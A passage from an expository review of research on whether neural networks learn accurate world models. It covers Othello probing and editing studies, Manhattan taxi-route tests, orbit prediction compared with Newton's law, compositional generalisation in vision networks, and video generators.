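Supporters of the breadth view can reply that variety makes a learner's job easier. Data from wide swings greatly improved even the badly chosen pendulum formula. In the regression experiments, an ordinary transformer with an ordinary objective found the general method once the tasks were varied enough, because variety had made memorising more complicated than using that method. Even the best possible learner cannot tell from a year of video which way the factory is wired.

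The regression experiments nevertheless count against the strongest form of the view, in which architecture and compute cannot raise the limit. Raventós and colleagues found that extra capacity raised the threshold, which was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for their standard 8-layer network and between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller one with 4 layers. With 2¹³ tasks, more data of the same breadth would move the small network towards the general method and the large one away from it. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold, though with some loss of accuracy. The variety needed depends on how strongly the network is biased towards simple rules and how easily it can memorise.

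## Does accurate prediction imply an accurate model?

If computing power is the main limit, a network should learn an accurate world model once its prediction error is low enough. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

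### The Othello networks

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. The network received only lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, from the training data.

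They then fitted probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that this did not convince her, because a flexible probe could itself compute the board from a record of the moves.

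Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for every disc changes at each turn. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct for 99.5% of them.

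Editing the network's activity showed that it uses this code. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.7 to 0.1. An earlier, more complicated edit by Li and colleagues worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, reducing average errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

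Later work has confirmed that these networks encode the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found similar encodings of the board in seven language models. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games with the same board but different rules, such as deleting trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe fitted to one game could edit the network's encoding of the board in the other game almost as well as a probe fitted to that other game. When the moves so far were consistent with both games, a separate mechanism in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied.

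jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network works out the board using many independent rules that each cover a small part of it. In one example that Mitchell quotes, a unit responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Such a rule is sometimes wrong, but together the rules are nearly always right. jylin04 could not rule out that the network had also learned a single short procedure.

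The network also seems to take shortcuts late in the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then deriving the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares may be legal moves by then, so simpler rules could be enough to identify them.

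The network's predictions are also less accurate late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network assigns to all illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. A test that checks only the top prediction misses most of this error.

### A street map from taxi routes

A perfect predictor would have none of these problems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules. The paper proves that if a network gives non-zero probability to exactly the legal next steps after every possible history, the network is also right about which longer sequences are legal.

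Nearly perfect prediction guarantees much less about a network's world model than perfect prediction does. In one published example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the state of the board, yet it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

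Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and one from random routes. The researchers also tested how the networks handled detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones.

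| | Shortest routes | Simulated traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Next turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
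| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, but it could not recover from a few unexpected turns. Even the network trained on random routes had an incoherent map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from its directions, using real streets wherever possible and adding a street only when the directions required one. The result had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain why the network's map was incoherent.

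The compression test is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sample 30 continuations of one, and the network fails if it gives any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other. If each continuation had 50 turns and the network misjudged one turn in 1,000 at random, it would fail on 78% of pairs. The detours are better evidence that the faulty maps matter in practice.

These results are also evidence about which limit matters most. The traffic network had 17 times as many parameters and 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet it handled detours slightly worse. Training on random routes, which contain turns that no sensible driver would take, helped a great deal. But the network trained on random routes also had nearly three times as much data as the traffic network, so the variety of routes may not explain the whole improvement.

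Othello networks show the same contrast. One trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, compared with 0.98 for one trained on random games. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves, the championship network completed only 5% of games legally, while the random-play network completed 97%. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random play includes the full set of possible moves, even bad ones that champions avoid. But the random-play network also trained on about 180 times as many games, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of more varied moves from the effect of more data.

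### The inductive bias probe

A network might also have a usable world model for its training task but not apply it to other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) develops the inductive bias probe to test for this. The rule a network infers from a few examples depends on its inductive bias, and a network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend on the states of that world.

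The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other inputs, then repeat the process with 100 different sets of labels. Let m(x) be the label that the network predicts for input x. The two measures are:

- respecting states: R = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state;
- distinguishing states: D = 1 − the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to different states.

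For example, suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line and can step left, step right or stay put. A network might predict these labels in four tasks:

| Moves | Final position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sequences that end at position 2 should always get the same label, but their labels match in only three of the four tasks, so R is 0.75. When each is compared with the sequence that ends at position 3, the labels differ in three of eight comparisons, so D is 0.375. A network that used the true positions would have a D of about 0.5, because two positions receive different random labels half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect. A network that gave every input the same label would score 1 on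 R and 0 on D.

On a line with five positions, a transformer always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. On Othello, a transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board.

The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves and 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, some predicted boards were wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover just "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

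This is compatible with the linear probes' high accuracy. If a probe is right about 99.5% of squares and its errors are independent, about 27% of boards contain at least one error. Those probes also needed about 100,000 examples to learn the code, whereas the inductive bias probe shows what a network relies on when it has only 100 examples.

It is less clear how well the scores predict performance on new tasks. After training on Othello, the transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without that training, even though neither score had improved. Across several architectures, networks with better scores tended to learn new tasks better, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

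### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which gave very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues test whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler's ellipses do has also learned Newton's law.

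The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word, or token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the planet's last position.

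In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. When the researchers trained the network on small tasks based on these quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

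Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our solar system, the network received the true force at 1% of the positions and poorly predicted the force at the rest.

The researchers also trained the network on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems. They then described its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

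The individual formulas probably mean little, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law. The changing results mainly show that the network did not apply one law throughout. The comparison was also uneven because the simple method was given the planet's mass, m₁, while the network could not have worked it out from the positions, since a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit.

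Missing masses do not explain all of the failure. In the test on our solar system, the network did poorly even though the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. A network they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the visible motion, also produced a nonsensical force law.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on large language models. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits and ten force values for each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but these 2025 models have since been superseded.

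### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the bins. A network that treats every bin as a separate word has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the codes for the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. In these codes, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravitational force depends on distance, which is hard to compute from codes that represent position so poorly.

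In smaller experiments on sine waves, the error of the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for this. The formula fails at larger scales. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens it predicts an almost perfect map, and Liu and colleagues saw the benefit of extra data shrink well before that point. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more.

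Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But when the network generates a long path, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, to teach the network to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

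These changes improved prediction, but the networks still did not encode force precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context, the number of past positions available to the network, to two. Two positions are enough under Newton's laws. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt², where a = −GM r₁ / |r₁|³

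M is the mass of the sun and a is the acceleration that gravity causes. In this study GM was 1 and Δt was 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.040, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

The researchers then probed the networks for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

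| Context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Under Newton's law, a single planet that stays bound to its sun follows an ellipse, so both an ellipse and the force law fit the training data. Prediction error alone therefore did not determine which one a network learned. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to all of them, so noise in any one position matters less than it does for a network given fewer. Anyone who chose between these networks by their long-range error would pick the one that encodes force less precisely.

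The result supports the view that the training method is the main limit, since a large network and 20 billion tokens had not produced a consistent force law. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and Sutton advised against building in such knowledge. Their problem was also easier because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, which meant the force depended only on the planet's position. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the suns' masses varied by up to a factor of ten. A network cannot infer the sun's mass from two positions, so one limited to them could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

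Probes also find only the quantities that researchers think to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The networks may rely on some other quantity that nobody has tested. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the networks' internal representation of force to check that the networks use it, as others had done for the Othello board.

### Does understanding require the right mechanism?

Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, and that scientific understanding requires the simple laws behind the data. They expect a network that computes forces to do better in conditions very different from those it was trained on, but they did not test this.

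One way to make the dispute more precise is to compare the questions each model can be used to answer. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of models that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed. A look-up table covers only a fixed list of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator based on gravity can show how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. The network that fits ellipses resembles an orrery. The network that computes forces is closer to a simulator, but it could not predict the effect of a heavier sun because it learned the force for only one solar mass.

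Mitchell also thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use. She compares the Othello network's many local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict planetary motion, and doubts that the network's rules would carry over to a 10 × 10 board. She suspects that people form general models partly because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints. The two-position context is one such constraint. If she is right, more computing power could make it easier for a network to do without a general rule.

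Others think the Othello networks are enough evidence that neural networks learn world models. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the Othello network as having learned an internal model of the board and the rules. In *Does AI Understand the World*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls the Othello work a compelling demonstration that language models build world models. He is comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent, though he considers the meaning of "understand" a question for philosophy.

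Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a correct model of states and transitions is not enough for understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a domino computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. A perfect simulation shows that no neighbouring domino hits it, but the deeper explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the model as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a world model can include any abstract concept, the claim that world models amount to understanding explains less and becomes harder to refute.

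Experiments can show whether the right mechanism improves prediction under new conditions, but they cannot decide which of these meanings of "understanding" is best. The theorems by Richens and colleagues do not answer the question about prediction, because an agent could get the same transition probabilities from ellipses as from forces as long as its environment stays the same.

A direct test of whether a network fits ellipses or computes forces would disturb an orbit partway through, for example by firing a spacecraft's engine. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would then be fitting one ellipse to positions from two different orbits. A network that computes the force from the last two positions should recover once both come from the new orbit. The disturbance should be small enough to keep the spacecraft at distances and speeds that occurred in training, so that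 only the break in the orbit is new.

Researchers could train both networks on undisturbed orbits and compare how much their errors rise after a disturbance. They could also train a long-context network on the same number of orbits, including some disturbed ones, and test it on other kinds of disturbance. If it recovered as well as the network restricted to two positions, more varied data could replace that restriction. If a much larger long-context network recovered after training only on undisturbed orbits, that would suggest computing power is the main limit.

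A short context might help only because the old orbit drops out of the input. To check whether the network's encoding of force matters, researchers would have to edit it and see whether the next predicted position moves by the amount Newton's law requires. If the edits had that effect, and the network also recovered better than one with an equally short context but no precise encoding of force, then the right mechanism would improve prediction in new conditions.

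## Do new combinations call for more data or for more varied data?

A new situation sometimes includes something absent from the training data, as when a spacecraft fires its engine partway through an orbit and no training orbit included a firing. More often, it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way, as when a cyclist tows a sofa round a roundabout in fog. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of elements that each occurred in training. To improve it, developers can collect more examples of the combinations they already have or add new combinations.

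### Why combinations outrun any dataset

If a scene has c features and each can take n values, there are n^c different scenes. Two features with ten values each give 100 scenes, and ten such features give 10 billion. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, could cover at most 4% of those 10 billion. Each further feature multiplies the number of scenes by ten, so a developer needs ten times as much data to keep the same coverage. But each feature adds only ten values, so ten features have 100 values in total. A network that learned each value separately and could combine them freely would therefore need only a tiny fraction of the scenes.

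Real collections fall short of that 4%, because people photograph some combinations often and others never. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) charted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M and found most of the grid empty. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent. The problem may be smaller than the grid suggests, since some pairs make little sense and people may not write in a caption that a seat is tiny.

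### Two results that seem to disagree

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reported in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks handle new combinations once the data and the network are large enough. Uselis and colleagues, however, reported that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem.

Redhardt and colleagues built artificial tasks out of modules. Each module is a table of weights Θ, and a task adds several of them together:

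y = Ω × ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

The input x is a list of 16 numbers. Each z sets how strongly a chosen module counts, and Ω is a final table of weights that all tasks share. A network receives x and a description of the task, and must produce y. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32.

The researchers withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks and used the rest to train fully connected networks, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Accuracy on the withheld tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough training tasks. Transformers needed fewer tasks than fully connected networks.

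The form of the task description made little difference. The network received the list of module weights in one version, a sentence naming the modules in another, and only worked examples of the task in a third. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² on withheld tasks was at least 0.95 for all six kinds of description, although some kinds needed a larger network.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can approximate every such task with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A network that memorised each task separately would need exponentially more. This supports the argument that large networks learn rules because rules require fewer units than memorisation, but the proof shows only that such a solution exists, and gradient descent may not find it.

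Uselis and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, to name two features of each picture, such as its colour and its shape. The datasets included coloured digits and simple three-dimensional scenes. Each feature had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other feature. To give the networks the best chance, the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the test itself.

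Networks trained with three values per feature and two combinations per value were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on new ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one feature fell much less, by between 3% and 17%. This suggests that the networks learn the easier feature properly and use it as a shortcut to guess the harder one.

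The researchers then trained on up to four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. Adding more values for each feature helped, even when the dataset stayed the same size, and so did showing each value in more combinations. Replacing ResNet-50 with a transformer did not improve the results.

### Amount and coverage

Much of the disagreement arises because "more data" can mean more examples of the same combinations or more combinations. Redhardt and colleagues increased the data by adding new tasks, and each new task was a new combination. They drew fresh inputs throughout training and did not test whether more examples of the same tasks would help. Uselis and colleagues tested the amount of data and its coverage separately, and only coverage made a large difference. Both papers therefore support collecting more combinations,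 much as the task-diversity threshold did for regression.

The main experiment by Uselis and colleagues also tested the effect of more data under unusually hard conditions. Each value appeared in only one combination, so every red object might be a square and every square red. A network could then identify shape from colour without making any training errors, and no number of extra pictures of the same combinations would correct it. The recordings of the pump and the light had the same problem. But Uselis and colleagues also tested photographs of real objects with two combinations per value, where colour alone no longer determines shape, and extra images again did not help.

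How much coverage a network needs is harder to compare. Uselis and colleagues found high accuracy on most datasets only when training included over 75% of the combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues got good results in large families of tasks after withholding most of them. The percentages exaggerate the gap, because a small share of a large set of combinations can still include each element in many contexts. On a grid of ten colours and ten shapes, 75% coverage pairs each colour with seven or eight shapes. If a researcher withholds 90% of the 560 ways to choose three modules, each module still appears in about ten of the remaining combinations.

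The training data also has to cover the modules in the right way. Performance dropped when Redhardt and colleagues left one module out of training, when they split the modules into two groups and never combined modules from different groups, and when they made a few modules very rare. It did not drop when they made a few modules very common.

In earlier work on language, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, trained transformers to translate English questions into database queries, keeping the network size and the number of training steps fixed. When the test questions combined grammatical rules in the same way as the training questions, errors levelled off after 100,000 to 300,000 examples. When the combinations differed, errors were still falling at nearly 900,000 examples, but even with a moderate difference they remained about ten times as high as when the combinations matched.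 More data therefore helped with new combinations, but a larger sample of questions usually contains more combinations too, so the experiment does not show whether the amount of data or its variety was responsible.

### Features that add

Both 2025 papers link success to the way a network encodes the parts of a combination. In the simplest case, the codes add:

code(red square) = code(red) + code(square)

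A network's codes are additive if its code for a red square is the sum of a code for red and a code for square. Changing red to green then shifts the code by the same amount whatever the shape, so what the network learns about colour from squares also applies to triangles. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the codes are exactly additive, two combinations for each value, such as red or square, are enough for the network to handle all the others.

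A grid of three colours and three shapes shows why. Suppose the network encodes each picture as two numbers, and a learner has seen only the six combinations without an asterisk:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (6, 2) | (2, 3) | (4, 6)\* |
| Green | (9, 3)\* | (5, 4) | (7, 7) |
| Blue | (7, 6) | (3, 7)\* | (5, 10) |

To find the code for a red triangle, the learner starts with a green triangle and adds the difference between a red circle and a green circle:

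(7, 7) + (2, 3) − (5, 4) = (4, 6)

The contributions of green and the circle cancel. The same method gives the green square from the red square, and the blue circle from the red circle. Once the learner has all the codes, it can build one classifier for colours and another for shapes. For a linear classifier to work on every combination, the proof also requires the codes for this grid to vary in five independent directions. The two numbers used here are enough only to show the arithmetic.

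The proof treats the six known codes as six independent equations, but only five are independent. The codes for the red square, green circle and blue triangle add up to (16, 16), and so do the other three, so any five determine the sixth. The result still holds because the proof also sets the average contribution of the colours to zero, and likewise for the shapes.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the general minimum as 1 + c(n − 1) well-chosen combinations for c features with n values each. That is five combinations for this grid and 91 for the ten features that produced 10 billion scenes.

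The known combinations must also be linked. If blue appeared only with triangles and triangles only in blue, adding and subtracting combinations could not separate blue's contribution from the triangle's. This explains why training with one combination per value fails, and why Redhardt's networks did badly when two groups of modules never mixed.

### Why two combinations are rarely enough

The proof starts from a network whose codes already add. Training on a few combinations does not usually produce one. Uselis and colleagues examined the codes of their trained networks and found three stages, which depended on the share of combinations in the training data:

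| Combinations in training | Features a probe can read | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | under 80% | weak | chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | strong (R² above 0.8) | over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the network encodes both features well enough for a probe to read them, but it fails on many new combinations. The researchers fitted the probes on examples of every combination, including those missing from the network's training. A probe can therefore learn to compensate for a disorderly encoding, which the network's own classifier couldn't learn to do without those examples.

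Redhardt and colleagues used a stricter test, fitting a linear probe on the training tasks and checking whether it could recover the module weights on withheld tasks. The probe's success closely tracked the network's own success on those tasks. Even when networks received the module weights directly, a probe could no longer recover them well from the deeper layers of those that failed to generalise. The network therefore had to preserve a clear description of the modules as well as receive one.

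If colour and shape are independent, 20 suitable combinations from a ten-by-ten grid contain enough information to handle all 100. A network that needs 75 combinations is making up for an inductive bias that does not favour additive codes. Training on more combinations works, but a better training method might achieve the same result with fewer. However, 20 combinations are enough only for a learner that assumes independence, and that assumption is sometimes wrong. For example, heating iron changes both its colour and much of its behaviour.

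Additive codes may also be necessary for one kind of generalization. Uselis and colleagues (2026) consider a linear classifier that gradient descent fits to a network's codes. They require it to handle every combination and to give the same answers whichever permitted set of combinations it learned from. For features with two values, they prove that the codes must then be additive and that changes in different features must shift the code in perpendicular directions. This requirement is stricter than most uses need, since developers usually train a network once on one dataset.

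The same paper proves that linear classifiers need codes with at least as many numbers as there are features, however many values each feature has, so ten features could fit into ten numbers. This is only a minimum, but it suggests that when large networks fail to combine features, lack of room in the code is not the cause.

### How pretrained networks fare

Large pretrained vision networks were trained on far more varied images than any of these experiments used. In a 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. As in the grid above, they worked out the contribution of each colour, shape or other feature from two combinations per value, and then classified new combinations.

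The best network exceeded 90% on at least one feature in every dataset. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on features related to shape, but neither was reliable on every feature. When the researchers fitted more flexible classifiers instead, all the pretrained networks beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and still improved as the classifiers learned from more combinations.

The 2026 paper measured the structure directly in CLIP, DINO and a third family, SigLIP. Sums of separate contributions accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in the codes, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Networks with more additive codes were also more accurate on new combinations. This correlation doesn't show that making a network's codes more additive would improve it, because the networks differ in many other ways. The combinations were also new only to the classifier, and the networks' pretraining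 data may have included similar ones. That makes the remaining errors more striking.

Image generators show a similar pattern. Redhardt and colleagues gave four of them 27 types of prompt, such as a request for a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. A vision-language model judged whether each picture contained the right elements. The generators tended to succeed more often on types of prompt whose elements a linear probe could read from their internal activity. How well the probe could read the elements accounted for 49 to 76% of the differences in success, depending on the generator. But this may be because difficult prompts make it harder both to generate the picture and to read the elements.

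### Falling and colliding objects

When objects move and collide, a network has to recognise which ones are present and predict how they affect each other. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simulated videos of simple shapes. Their networks were small compared with current video generators, but the experiments separate several kinds of novelty that real footage mixes together.

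Each video in the test of combinations showed a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and other balls, falling and colliding. Eight types give 70 possible sets of four, which the researchers call templates. They kept ten templates for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Templates in training | Training videos | Parameters | Implausible, familiar templates | Implausible, new templates |
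|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

More templates helped greatly. Each template had 100,000 videos, so the amount of data rose along with the coverage, and the table can't fully separate their effects. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so longer training does not explain the improvement. Network size also mattered, since with 60 templates the smaller network produced more than twice as many implausible videos as the larger one. This agrees with Redhardt's finding that extra size helps once the data are varied enough.

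The six templates in the smallest set were chosen so that every pair of object types interacted in at least one of them, but two-thirds of the videos for new templates were still implausible. Seeing every pair was therefore not enough for the network to predict what happens when several objects interact at once. An additive code can record which objects are present, but the network also has to learn how their motion depends on all of them jointly.

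In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks on 200,000 videos of a ball moving at a constant speed, and left out a range of middle speeds. When the gap was wide, the networks predicted that a ball starting at a middle speed would drift towards one of the speeds in the training videos. When the researchers narrowed the gap without adding videos, the networks predicted most of the missing speeds correctly, so the improvement came from better coverage alone.

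The networks did much worse on speeds outside the training range. With 3 million training videos, the largest network in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 on familiar speeds, close to the 0.010 that came from measuring the videos. Outside the range of speeds and sizes in training, the error was 0.427. Neither a hundredfold increase in videos nor a larger network reliably reduced this error. A new combination is made up of values within the known range, but additive codes for known speeds do not determine the code for a speed faster than any in training. The pendulum formulas failed in the same way when extrapolating from small swings to wide ones.

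Kang and colleagues describe the networks as imitating the most similar training example. In all 1,400 test cases, a network trained on videos of red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square or a red square into a ball. But colour and shape always went together in the training videos, so the rule "blue things are square" fitted them as well as the rule that objects keep their shape. The result shows which rule the network learns when the data fit both (its inductive bias), but not that it would still learn that rule from videos that contradicted it.

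### What a decisive test would vary

A better test would separate amount from coverage and use the same new combinations throughout. In the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, the set of new combinations shrinks as coverage grows, which makes the scores harder to compare. On a ten-by-ten grid of colours and shapes, researchers could instead set aside 20 combinations and train networks on four datasets:

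| Total images | 20 combinations | 80 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 of each | 1,250 of each |
| 400,000 | 20,000 of each | 5,000 of each |

The 20 training combinations would have to be linked, with each value appearing in two of them, so that a learner with additive codes could work out the other combinations. All the networks should train for the same number of steps. If 100,000 images of 80 combinations gave better results than 400,000 images of 20, coverage of combinations would matter more than the number of images.

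The researchers could then repeat the experiment with networks of very different sizes, and with objectives or architectures that favour additive codes. If much larger networks succeeded with only 20 combinations, computing power would be the main limit in this setting. If larger networks failed but a different objective or architecture succeeded, the limit would be the training method. If neither helped and only the 80 combinations worked, the case for breadth would be much stronger. The researchers could also test whether the answer holds for predicting what happens next, by replacing the colours and shapes with colliding objects and varying the number of videos and the number of templates independently.

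## Do larger video models track the physical state of a scene?

Kang and colleagues studied small networks and simple shapes. Commercial video generators are much larger and learn from far more varied footage, and their makers increasingly present them as simulators of the world. OpenAI titled its 2024 report on the generator Sora *Video generation models as world simulators*. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind called video models "zero-shot learners and reasoners", meaning the models can do tasks outside their training. Their evidence was that Veo 3, given a picture and an instruction, could generate videos that showed a path through a maze or how to use a tool. Google DeepMind also called Genie 3, which generates scenes a user can move around in, "a new frontier for world models".

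In June 2026, NVIDIA presented Cosmos 3, which combines video with robot actions, as "omnimodal world models for physical AI". By late 2026 the strongest generators also included Google's Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax's H3, an open model with 33 billion parameters.

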